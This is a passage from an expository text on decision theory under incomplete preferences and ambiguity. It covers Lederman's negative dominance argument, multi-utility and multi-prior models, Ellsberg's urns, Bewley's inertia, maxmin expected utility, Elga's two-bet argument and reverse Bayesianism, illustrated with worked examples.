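
Both functions rank the game above what Mira has, but each ranks a different prize above what she has. So she must prefer the game, although she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has. This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one gamble to another, she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second.

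Clara's boxes do not violate this principle. She prefers the Pinot noir with a dollar, which might be in the left box, to the plain Pinot noir, which might be in the right box, even though the two never occur in the same state. One can therefore require Clara to take the dollar and still let Mira refuse the game.

It would be natural to blame the averages, which hide the fact that Mira can only gain one thing by losing the other. But Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, derives the same preference from weaker assumptions. Averages are needed only for gambles in which one of the two goods varies, and for these the assumption says little more than that Mira values each good steadily and is neutral about risk. The other main assumption is independence. Writing (4, −2) for a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles, the argument runs as follows:

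1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0). She is also indifferent between what she has and a coin toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between what she has and a gamble that gives each of these four results a probability of one quarter.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change adds four of one good and takes nothing away, so she prefers the new gamble to what she has.
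4. She is indifferent between a coin toss over (−4, 4) and (0, 4) and its average, (−2, 4), because only matchsticks vary. Likewise, a coin toss over (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good to her as (4, −2).
5. By independence, she is indifferent between the improved gamble and a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to what she has.

Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if the agent is risk-averse, values each additional marble less than the last, or would accept some trades between the goods. The argument does require that she lack a preference about some trades in each direction, so it would not apply if Mira could rank every trade of marbles for matchsticks.

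Mira's case is also a problem for Competitiveness. Suppose she is offered two gambles on the same coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The first is as good to her as getting nothing, and the second is as good as getting one marble for certain. But she cannot rank the two gambles' outcomes on either heads or tails, so Competitiveness permits her to choose the first. The principle therefore conflicts with the ordinary treatment of gambles on a single good, even without assuming independence.

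### Which principle should go?

An agent with gaps like Mira's has to give up negative dominance, independence, or the modest assumption about gambles on one good. Negative dominance is hard to deny when preferences are complete, because it then requires only that if every prize of one gamble is at least as good as every prize of another, the first gamble is at least as good as the second.

Lederman's main argument for keeping it is that Mira doesn't care about coin tosses in themselves. If she prefers the game, something about its prizes should explain why. Suppose she may choose freely between keeping her collection and making either trade. It would be strange if she had to give up her collection just because a coin toss would determine which trade she made.

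He also gives a starker case against a principle of Ryan Doody's. Suppose Mira must choose between gaining one marble and one matchstick for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble brings her nothing with probability 0.6, nine matchsticks in exchange for three marbles with probability 0.2, and nine marbles in exchange for three matchsticks with probability 0.2. The gamble is worth 4.8 on both of her functions and the certain gain is worth 4, so she must prefer the gamble. Yet the gamble is more likely than not to leave her worse off than the certain gain would, and she prefers none of its possible outcomes to that gain.

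Francis and Gustafsson think that negative dominance should be rejected, and they give the example of a job with two possible packages. The plain one pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery one is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. An employee might be unable to rank the plain package against either of these outcomes. But the mystery package averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so if the value she places on each extra dollar and each extra day stays constant, she has good reason to prefer the plain one. When asked to explain this preference, they reply that she cares about money and holidays, not about whether a package is better overall.

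This seems right about the job, and it gives Mira a good explanation for preferring the Hard Game, since on average she gets more of both things she loves. The explanation is less comforting in the 0.6 case, where she will usually get more of neither. But people with complete preferences also accept gambles that usually leave them worse off, when the less likely prizes are good enough. Unlike them, Mira can't say that either prize is good enough.

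Lederman suggests a further explanation for those who, like Broome, regard gaps as vagueness. It could be definitely true that the game is better for Mira, even though neither prize is definitely better than what she has. This does not help someone who thinks the options are incomparable in a deeper sense.

Lederman also constructs a consistent theory that gives up independence but keeps both stochastic dominance and negative dominance. It values a gamble at its average whenever the agent can rank all its prizes. Mira then finds a coin toss between gaining four of each good and losing two of each as good as gaining one of each. She doesn't find the Hard Game as good as that, although it has the same averages. However, no set of utility functions represents her preferences by their expected values. Lederman is not sure that this theory is correct either.

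*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) argues against incomparability by showing that incomparable values make a weak form of negative dominance conflict with a principle about groups. Under that principle, a lottery is better if it gives some people an unambiguously better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. The argument will not persuade anyone who already compares gambles with a set of utility functions, because that method violates negative dominance.

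### One probability, several utility functions

Clara's calculation with the boxes is an instance of a general model that *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) characterises axiomatically. The paper uses the framework Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state. For example, an act might give equal chances of $10 and $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10 if they do not. The act specifies the odds within each lottery but not the odds of a Republican win.

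In the single-prior expected multi-utility model, the agent has one probability distribution P over the states and a set U of utility functions. For acts f and g,

f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(s) × E(f(s), u) ≥ Σ P(s) × E(g(s), u) for every u in U,

where E(f(s), u) is the expected value of u under the lottery that f assigns to state s. If U has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility. If the acts give the same lottery in every state, P makes no difference, and the formula becomes the one in Dubra and colleagues' theorem.

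Ok and colleagues call the gaps in this model indecisiveness in tastes. They contrast it with indecisiveness in beliefs, where the agent has one utility function but a set of priors, and weakly prefers f to g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior. Economists call this second model Knightian uncertainty. Irene is indecisive in her tastes, while Neth's example of a person with no opinion on whether life on Mars is more likely than rain illustrates indecisiveness in beliefs. Karni and Vierø measure the two kinds of incompleteness separately.

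| | One probability distribution | Several |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | Complete preferences | Can rank all prizes and lotteries, but not all bets |
| Several | Can rank all bets with the same two ranked prizes, but not all prizes | May be unable to rank some prizes and some bets |

The entry for one distribution and several utility functions follows from the formula. Suppose Clara strictly prefers a prize b to a prize w, and compares a bet that pays b if E happens and w otherwise with a bet on F that has the same prizes. On each function, the expected values differ by (P(E) − P(F)) × (u(b) − u(w)). Since u(b) is at least u(w) on every function, none gives the bet on the less likely event a higher expected value. She can therefore compare any two such bets, which is what Neth's Restricted Ordering requires. So the model suits a subjectivist who insists on a definite probability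 for every event but accepts gaps in values.

Each of the two models thus leaves part of the agent's preferences complete. Ok and colleagues prove that, given independence and continuity, an agent meets a condition of partial completeness exactly when she fits at least one of the models. Such an agent may be indecisive in her tastes or in her beliefs, but not both.

### When tastes and beliefs are both indecisive

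Many people are surely indecisive in both ways, and the mathematics is then less tidy. Suppose Clara and her brother Daniel want to make decisions together. Both assign a utility of 1 to a dinner and 0 to getting nothing, but they assign different utilities to a concert and different probabilities to the weather.

| | Probability of rain | Utility of the concert | Concert if it rains, otherwise nothing | A 10% chance of the dinner |
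|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Daniel | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Clara and Daniel both prefer the chance of the dinner, but someone who split the difference between them on both questions would prefer the concert bet. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, cite their earlier theorem that every other compromise fails too. If two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree on the order of at least one pair of prizes, the only probability-utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are each person's own.

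If they disagreed only about the concert, they could safely average their utilities, as Tomas could average his two functions. They could also average their probabilities if they disagreed only about rain. When they disagree about both, a set of probability-utility pairs that represents their shared preferences need not contain any pair between theirs. The geometric proof of the multi-utility theorem relied on such averages, so Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extend the partial ordering step by step to complete ones while preserving their other axioms.

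They start from strict preference alone, without assuming separate probabilities or utilities, and show that preferences satisfying their axioms can be represented by a set of probability-utility pairs. Because beliefs and tastes come in pairs, an agent can consult Clara's probability with Clara's utilities and Daniel's with Daniel's, without having to consider Clara's probability with Daniel's utilities. One limitation is that the utilities are only almost independent of the state, meaning that, with high probability, a lottery's value varies between states by no more than a chosen small amount.

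Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni also started from a strict partial order in 2013. They gave axioms both for the single-prior model and for one that allows several priors and several utility functions, as Riella (2015) explains in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*. Riella derives both models from weak preference instead. His single-prior version allows any compact metric space of prizes, but his version with several priors requires a finite number of prizes, as did all the earlier ones. Tomas's treatments involve every length of life from 0 to 50 years, so they fit Riella's single-prior version but not the one with several priors.

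## An urn of unknown composition: one probability or many?

Maya wins $100 if the ball she draws from one of two urns is the colour she bet on. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, but she doesn't know how many are red. Whether she has to bet on red or black, she prefers to draw from the known urn. With either urn, she doesn't care which colour she bets on.

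Unlike Clara, who could not rank her two wines, Maya can easily rank her possible prizes, $100 and nothing. Her difficulty is judging the odds. Daniel Ellsberg devised this choice. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that such preferences are deliberate and orderly, although nobody can infer even approximate probabilities from them.

To see why, let q be Maya's probability of drawing red from the known urn and p her probability of drawing red from the unknown one. She prefers the known urn for red, so q > p. She also prefers it for black, so 1 − q > 1 − p, and therefore q < p. No pair of numbers meets both conditions. Her attitude to risk can't explain the conflict, because any utility function that ranks $100 above nothing leads to the same two inequalities. A single probability also can't represent someone who prefers the unknown urn for both colours. Ellsberg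 met a few such people and thought them no less reasonable than the majority.

He also described a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Ticket | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people he asked preferred ticket 1 to ticket 2, and ticket 4 to ticket 3. But tickets 1 and 2 pay the same on yellow, as do tickets 3 and 4. By Savage's sure-thing principle, the yellow column should make no difference, so anyone who prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2 should also prefer ticket 3 to ticket 4. The tickets people usually choose have known chances of winning, one third for ticket 1 and two thirds for ticket 4, while the chances for tickets 2 and 3 depend on the unknown proportion.

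Ellsberg tried these choices on leading decision theorists and gave them time to think. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them and felt guilty. Savage himself broke them when Ellsberg tested him. A group this small and select tells us little about people in general, but their choices are awkward for Savage, because he defended his axioms as maxims that a person would want to follow after reflection. The statistician Harry Roberts replied that the violations were mistakes that people would correct once they understood them. This may be true of many people, but not of those who understood the axioms and still kept their preferences.

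### Risk, uncertainty and a set of priors

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where she does not. Maya faces risk with the known urn. Knight used the distinction to explain profit, because he thought the function of an entrepreneur was to make investments whose outcomes are uncertain in this sense.

Subjectivists accept that Maya knows more about one urn than the other, but they deny that she needs a different kind of belief for each. If she considers red and black equally likely in both urns, her probability of red is 0.5 in both. Savage conceded that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others, but he knew of no satisfactory way to build this into a theory.

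Maya has some information about the unknown urn. In the 1950s, theorists had several rules for choosing under complete ignorance, based only on the best and worst results of each act. Every ticket on either urn pays $100 at best and nothing at worst, so those rules would make her indifferent between them all. To explain her preferences, a theory has to use her partial information. Ellsberg called such in-between cases "ambiguous".

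The main proposal is to represent Maya's beliefs by a set of priors. Suppose she learns only that between 40 and 60 of the balls in the unknown urn are red. Her set then contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, we can measure the tickets' expected values in dollars.

| What she holds | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
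| A ticket on either colour, known urn | 50 | 50 |
| A ticket on red, unknown urn | 40 | 60 |
| A ticket on black, unknown urn | 40 | 60 |
| Both tickets on the same draw from the unknown urn | 100 | 100 |

The last row shows why the whole set of priors matters, not just its limits. One of the two tickets must win, and the prior that is worst for red is best for black, so adding their separate ranges wrongly suggests that the pair could be worth anything from $80 to $120. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns that lower and upper probabilities leave out part of a person's beliefs.

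When new evidence arrives, the standard rule is to update each prior separately. Suppose Maya draws from the unknown urn, putting each ball back, and her priors range from one equivalent to having seen 4 reds in 10 draws to one equivalent to 6 in 10. After she sees 45 reds in 90 draws, her range for the probability of red narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51. But if her set also contained a rigid prior like the one imagined for Leo, equivalent to 400,000 reds in a million draws, the lower limit would still be about 0.4. So someone who keeps every prior that the evidence doesn't strictly exclude may learn almost nothing.

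### Preferring only what every prior favours

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, removes completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The result is the model with one utility function and several priors that came up with the two closed boxes. For acts f and g and a set of priors C,

f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s)) for every P in C.

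Maya cannot rank a ticket on red from the unknown urn against one from the known urn, because the first is worth between $40 and $60 and the second is worth $50. She still could not rank them if the unknown urn paid $110, since its ticket would then be worth between $44 and $66. Its prize would have to be above $125 for its ticket to be worth more than the known urn's under every prior, or below about $83 for it to be worth less under every prior.

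So Bewley's rule does not imply that Maya prefers the known urn. To predict what she does, he also assumes inertia, meaning that she gives up the status quo only for something she prefers. Suppose she has cash and can buy any ticket for $45. A ticket on the known urn has an expected profit of $5, so she buys it, whichever colour it is on. A ticket on the unknown urn has an expected profit of between −$5 and $15, so she keeps her money. She acts as Ellsberg's subjects did, even though she prefers neither urn to the other.

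Inertia also explains why she might refuse to trade. She would buy the unknown ticket for less than $40 and sell it for more than $60, but would do neither at prices in between. Ann's buying and selling prices for a bet on rain differed in the same way.

As with Clara's rule of keeping what she had, the outcome depends on where Maya starts, and inertia does not predict her choice if she has no ticket and must take one for free. This is a weakness if we want to explain why people prefer the known urn whatever they start with. Bewley's aims are more modest. He takes rationality to mean that people serve their interests as well as they can, and does not assume that everything they do reveals a preference. If Maya's preferences permit either ticket and she picks the known one, the theory allows her choice but does not explain it.

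Bewley's framework uses lotteries with stated odds. *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) instead starts from judgements about which events are more likely, as Savage and Neth did, but allows some pairs to be unranked. It gives conditions under which one event is at least as likely as another exactly when every prior in some set assigns it at least as high a probability. Any set with two different priors leaves at least one pair of events unranked.

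Their main condition concerns two lists of events in which each state occurs equally often. If Maya judges every event on the first list except the last to be at least as likely as its partner on the second, she must judge the last event on the second list to be at least as likely as its partner on the first. This holds even if that last pair occurs several times. The condition rules out contradictions and, when Maya has left some events uncompared, also fills in comparisons that her other judgements imply. This gives a subjective theory for people who cannot say which of two events is more likely, which Neth's theorem did not provide.

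### Judging each act by its worst prior

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. It gives each act the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set assigns to it:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

Each ticket on the unknown urn is now worth $40 to Maya, and each ticket on the known urn is worth $50. She strictly prefers the known urn for both colours, whatever she starts with, so this rule fits Ellsberg's pattern better than Bewley's rule does. Her preferences are also complete, since the rule assigns every act a number.

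What she gives up is independence. She values a ticket on red from the unknown urn at $40, and a ticket on black the same. But suppose a coin toss decides which of the two she gets. Under any prior P, this gamble is worth

0.5 × 100 × P(red) + 0.5 × 100 × P(black) = 50.

She therefore prefers a coin toss between two equally good tickets to either one, which independence rules out. Bewley keeps independence and gives up completeness, while Gilboa and Schmeidler do the opposite.

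The obvious objection to maxmin is that it is too pessimistic, since if one prior in the set makes an act look terrible, none of the others can make up for it. Ellsberg thought that people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the worst. His own rule was a weighted average of an act's expected value on the best estimate and its lowest expected value. If Maya's best estimate is 0.5 and she gives it a weight of one quarter, the unknown ticket is worth 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 40 = $42.50. In his doctoral thesis he added the highest expected value to the average, so that the rule could also describe people who like the unknown urn. Adding weights lets a rule fit more behaviour but makes its predictions less specific.

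### Raiffa's coin toss

Raiffa, who had felt guilty about his own choices, gave a simple reply in 1961. Maya can toss a fair coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. If a fraction r of the balls are red, her chance of winning is

0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r) = 0.5,

whatever r is. So if she may choose the colour, the unknown urn gives her the same even chance as the known one, and she has no reason to pay more for the known urn. The toss even protects her against someone who has filled the urn to make her lose.

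He also used a coin to argue that the usual preferences conflict with each other. His example used the three-colour urn, but the argument is easier to follow with two urns. Under option A, Maya gets a ticket on the known urn, for red if the coin lands heads and for black if it lands tails. Option B is the same with the unknown urn. She prefers the known urn's ticket whichever way the coin lands, so it seems that she should prefer option A. Yet both options give her a 50% chance of winning, because whichever ball is drawn, the coin gives her an even chance of having bet on its colour.

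Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. This is a fair objection when the colour is fixed, since a toss doesn't help someone who holds a ticket on red and cannot exchange it. But Raiffa's second argument needs only an imaginary coin, and it shows that someone who follows maxmin must care about the order of events. Option B is worth $50 to her before the toss but only $40 afterwards, whichever way the coin lands, because she then holds an ordinary ticket on one colour.

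This can make her pay to stay ignorant. Suppose she has option B and knows that, after the toss, someone will offer her $45 for her ticket. If she sees the coin, she will value the ticket at $40 and sell it. If she doesn't see it, she will value the ticket at $50 and keep it. She would therefore pay $4 in advance not to see the coin, because $50 minus $4 is $46, which is more than the $45 she would get by selling. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) mentions the willingness to pay to avoid relevant information as a known drawback of maxmin.

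If Maya follows Bewley, she keeps the ticket even after seeing the coin, because $45 is not better than the ticket under every prior. But her probability of winning still widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.4 to 0.6, however the coin lands. Philosophers call this dilation. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, reports that some philosophers find it counterintuitive and that Joyce has defended it. The defence is easiest to accept if we remember from the last row of the table that Maya's doubts about red and black cancelled out before the toss but no longer do after it.

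### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) offers a more general argument against sets of priors. In its opening example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would have a single number, even though a range such as 10% to 80% may seem a natural answer.

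He considers two bets on some proposition H. The agent will be offered bet A and then, immediately, bet B. She knows this in advance, learns nothing about H in between, and values each dollar equally.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value when P(H) = p | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p | 12.50 | −5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −7.50 | 10 |
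| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a single probability p takes bet A if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so she may have good reason to take only one bet, but she will never refuse both. For an agent with priors from 0.1 to 0.8, neither bet is better than not betting under every prior. If she follows Bewley and considers the bets one at a time, she refuses each and misses the $5 she would be certain to gain by taking both.

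The argument also works with a narrower set. Maya's range of 0.4 to 0.6 is just narrow enough that neither bet on red from the unknown urn has a negative expected value. But if each bet risked $10 to win $11, each would have a negative expected value under some of her priors, even though taking both would guarantee her a $1 profit.

Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both bets. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who had considered a similar case, accepted that one might, because an agent with several permissible probabilities need not use the same one for both decisions. Elga admits that he has no further argument for the premise and asks readers to imagine the agent vividly. Most will probably agree with him, because the agent cares only about money and has turned down a sure profit that she knew she would be offered.

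Defenders of sets of priors therefore need a rule that stops her from refusing both bets. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, here 0.45. She would then take bet A, but she would also value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga objects that evidence too weak to determine an exact probability can hardly determine an exact price. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow her range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she then accepts bet B. But this would mean that someone becomes more confident of rain merely because she decided to put on a raincoat.

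### Planning across the bets

The most promising answer is to evaluate whole plans, as Petersen did for trades. There are four of them.

| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | 5 | 5 |
| Take only bet A | −5 | 12.50 |
| Take only bet B | −7.50 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Taking both is better than refusing both under every prior, so refusing both is not maximal. The other three plans remain unranked against each other. Bewley's inertia gives an even more definite answer when we apply it to plans. If having no bets is the status quo, the agent takes both, because that is the only plan she prefers to the status quo.

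Elga rejects the appeal to planning. In his example, Sally cares only about money. In one situation she has refused bet A and now faces bet B. In another, nobody offered her bet A. Her beliefs about H and the monetary results of accepting or refusing bet B are the same in both situations. Elga argues that rationality must therefore require the same of her in both, but a rule about plans forbids her to refuse bet B in the first situation and not in the second. He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but the sequence is not.

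This is Gustafsson's decision-tree separability again, and the reply is the same as for Clara's trades. Sally has no preference about bet B on its own, so she can base her choice on her earlier refusal. If one rejects this reply, Elga's argument is strong against Bewley's rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, accept that an agent with a set of priors can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

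An agent who follows maxmin does not need to consider her past choices. If she accepts bet A, she will see that adding bet B turns a possible expected loss into a certain $5, so she will accept it too. If she refuses bet A, bet B will have a lowest expected value of −$7.50 and she will refuse it. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, and she accepts. Elga concedes in his errata that his argument fails against maxmin for this reason, and credits Nils-Eric Sahlin, Paul Weirich and Teddy Seidenfeld with the point. An agent who follows maxmin may still pay to avoid seeing a coin.

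Chandler similarly objects that Elga's calculation ignores how the value of accepting or refusing bet A depends on what the agent expects to do about bet B. Chandler also shows that a slightly weaker version of Elga's premise holds for at least one well-known rule for sets of priors, though it fails for the most permissive rules. So the two bets count against some uses of a set of priors, especially by agents who consider each bet in isolation, but they do not show that every belief must be a single number.

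### Evidence too thin for one number

The strongest defenders of using a set of priors say that even an ideal reasoner should sometimes do so, not only someone who has no time to think. The philosopher James Joyce holds that we should respond to incomplete evidence by not assigning precise probabilities, even when the evidence is symmetrical. Maya has good evidence for a probability of 0.5 in the known urn, but in the unknown urn she merely lacks evidence favouring either colour. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, adds that even an agent with unlimited powers of thought might have an imprecise probability, because reflection cannot make up for missing information.

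Equal probabilities also depend on how one describes the possibilities, as they did with rain and snow, and Chandler points out that the same problem arises for continuous quantities. Suppose Maya knows only that a car took between one and two hours to travel 60 miles. If she spreads her probability evenly over the possible times, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is one half. But she also knows that the car's average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and that it took less than an hour and a half if it averaged more than 40. If she spreads her probability evenly over the speeds, the probability is two thirds. With a set of priors, she can include both distributions without having to treat either as the right one.

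A subjectivist can reply that a single prior already distinguishes the two urns. Suppose Maya draws a red ball from each and puts it back. Her probability of drawing red again from the known urn is still 0.5. If she initially considered every possible number of red balls in the unknown urn equally likely, her probability for that urn rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Her beliefs about the unknown urn are less stable, and this seems to be much of what people mean when they say they are less sure about it. This difference does not justify preferring the known urn for a single bet, but the subjectivist thinks that preference is unjustified anyway.

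The subjectivist can also ask where the limits of the range come from. Maya had a good reason to use 0.4 and 0.6, because someone told her how many red balls there might be. Nobody told us anything similar about the stranger's bag. If the evidence is too vague to support 45%, it is hard to see how it can support a range with sharp limits at 10% and 80%. The limits can be vague too, but then the agent needs a rule for choosing with vague limits. This objection weakens the claim that sets of priors fit thin evidence exactly, though a rough range may still misrepresent the agent's beliefs less than a single number would.

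Joyce also defends the probability axioms by arguing that rational people aim for accurate beliefs, meaning beliefs close to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that this defense is inconsistent with his support for imprecise beliefs. They rely on a theorem that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, which is a measure of accuracy by which a person expects her own beliefs to score better than any others. The result does not affect Bewley's theory, because he derives his set of priors from preferences.

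### Letting the stakes decide

Bewley's Maya has the same set of priors however much money is at stake. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, thinks this is a mistake. In his example, an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportion, and 9 of the 15 balls drawn so far, with replacement, were black. An agent can accept or refuse two bets on the next draw.

| | Black | White |
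|---|---|---|
| Small bet | +$15 | −$10 |
| Large bet | +$1.5 million | −$1 million |

Either bet has a positive expected value if the probability of black is above 0.4. Hill thinks that even an agent who values every dollar equally can reasonably accept the small bet and have no preference about the large one. The sample gives some support to a probability above 0.4, since at least 9 black balls would come up only about 9.5% of the time if the true proportion were 0.4. This evidence may be good enough to risk ten dollars but not a million.

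Hill proposes that an agent's preferences are indeterminate exactly when her confidence in the beliefs she needs does not match the stakes. We can represent this with a series of sets of priors, with wider sets for higher stakes. Suppose she uses probabilities of black from 0.5 to 0.7 for small stakes, and from 0.3 to 0.8 for large ones. The small bet is then worth between $2.50 and $7.50, so she accepts it. The large bet is worth between −$250,000 and $1 million, so her preference is indeterminate.

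This violates independence, because the large bet is the small one multiplied by 100,000. Hill weakens independence to require only that, if the agent has preferences about both bets, they go the same way. He weakens transitivity similarly. Suppose someone raises the bet in steps, each adding $15 to the possible gain and $10 to the possible loss. The agent might prefer every step to the one before, yet have no preference between the last step and not betting.

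Whether she takes every step depends on how the stakes are measured, which Hill's theory leaves open. If the stakes are the largest difference between the two options, every step involves only $15, and she could end up with the million-dollar bet. If they are the worst possible loss, the later steps count as high stakes and she becomes unwilling to continue. The second measure seems better for someone who wants to avoid being led into a risk she would not take in one go.

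Hill also distinguishes two ways to choose when an agent's preferences don't settle the matter. She can rely only on beliefs she holds with enough confidence for the stakes, like a government that bases its climate policy on firmly established science. Or she can use all her beliefs, including hunches, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling. Knight's entrepreneur can therefore invest without claiming to be sure of the odds.

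Matching precision to the stakes is plausible, since people demand better evidence before a larger commitment, but it only partly answers Elga's objection. For ten-dollar bets on H, the agent might use a probability range of 0.2 to 0.5 and accept bet A. But if the bets were in millions and she returned to the range of 0.1 to 0.8, she could refuse both and miss a certain $5 million. To avoid this, she would still have to consider the two bets together.

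### How much completeness can one add?

Under Bewley's rule, a single prior can block a preference. In 2011, Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite extreme, a rule under which one act is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under at least one prior. These "justifiable" preferences are complete but not transitive, like Tomas's ranking when one favourable formula was enough. With priors from 0.4 to 0.6, Maya would consider the unknown ticket at least as good as $50, because it is worth $60 under one prior. She would also consider $45 at least as good as the ticket, because the ticket is worth only $40 under another. Transitivity would then require her to consider $45 at least as good as $50, but she prefers $50.

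A paper from September 2025, *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, examines what lies between these extremes. Its general model is like a panel of experts, each with a set of priors. One act is at least as good as another if at least one expert's priors all favour the first. The paper then adds completeness and a weak form of transitivity, both separately and together. The weak form only rules out reversals like Maya's, where an uncertain act connects two certain prizes in the wrong order.

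The results use two tests for whether f is at least as good as g:

- For at least one expert, every prior favours f.
- For every expert, at least one prior favours f.

If the preferences are complete, we can represent them by a rule that ranks f at least as good as g when f passes either test. If they satisfy weak transitivity, we can represent them by a rule that requires f to pass both. If they meet both requirements, the rule averages the margins by which f passes or fails the two tests, and f is at least as good as g when the average is not negative.

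Suppose the panel has only one expert, whose priors run from 0.4 to 0.6, and Maya compares a ticket on the unknown urn with a sum of money. If an option needs to pass only one of the two tests, she ranks the ticket as equal to every sum from $40 to $60, which repeats the intransitive pattern. If it must pass both, she cannot rank the ticket against any sum strictly between $40 and $60, as under Bewley's rule. If she averages the margins, the ticket is worth $50.

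The midpoint rule would give the same price, so Elga's complaint applies here too. An agent who began with a range of probabilities ends up with a price exact to the penny. In this model, an exact price does not require a single expert. Completeness and a consistent ranking of sums of money are enough to give every uncertain act an exact value in utility, even though the agent may still violate transitivity when she compares uncertain acts with each other. An agent who finds such exactness unjustified has to keep some gaps in her preferences, as Bewley does, or tolerate reversals like the one between $45 and $50. Maxmin lies outside this model because it violates independence, but it also gives the ticket an exact price, $40.

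## A drug with an unforeseen side effect: when the list of states is incomplete

Maya did not know how many balls in the urn were red, but she knew that the one she drew would be red or black. People often know less than this. Leila, a doctor, is thinking of prescribing a new drug. She thinks it will either cure her patient, with a probability of 0.6, or have no effect, with a probability of 0.4. Then a colleague mentions that someone on the same drug lost much of his hearing. This possibility had never occurred to Leila, so she had not given it even a low probability.

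In *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, Svetlova and van Elst (2012) distinguish ambiguity, where an agent knows the possible states but not their probabilities, from unawareness, where she does not know all the states. A set of priors may help Maya with ambiguity, but it does not help Leila, because every prior in the set covers the same list of states. If that list omits hearing loss, using more priors will not add it. When her colleague spoke, Leila experienced awareness growth, which means learning of a state or outcome one had not considered.

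### Why updating cannot add a state

When Leila learns that an event E has happened, Bayes' rule tells her to replace her probability for any event A with

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

This removes the states in which E does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. It can't add a state to her list. Her probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 also already add up to 1, so no probability is left for a new state.

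We could add hearing loss to her original list with a probability of zero. If she then learned that her patient had lost his hearing, she would have to divide by zero to apply the formula. If she learned something less conclusive, such as her colleague's story, the probability would stay at zero, as it did for the chances of rain that Ann had ruled out.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases: the new state takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between the old ones do not change. If the new state gets probability q, each old state s goes from P(s) to

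P⁺(s) = (1 − q) × P(s).

If Leila gives hearing loss a probability of 0.1, the probability of a cure becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the probability of no effect becomes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A cure is still 1.5 times as likely as no effect. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because ordinary Bayesian updating undoes the change. If a test showed that this patient's hearing was not at risk, she would divide both numbers by 0.9 and get back 0.6 and 0.4.

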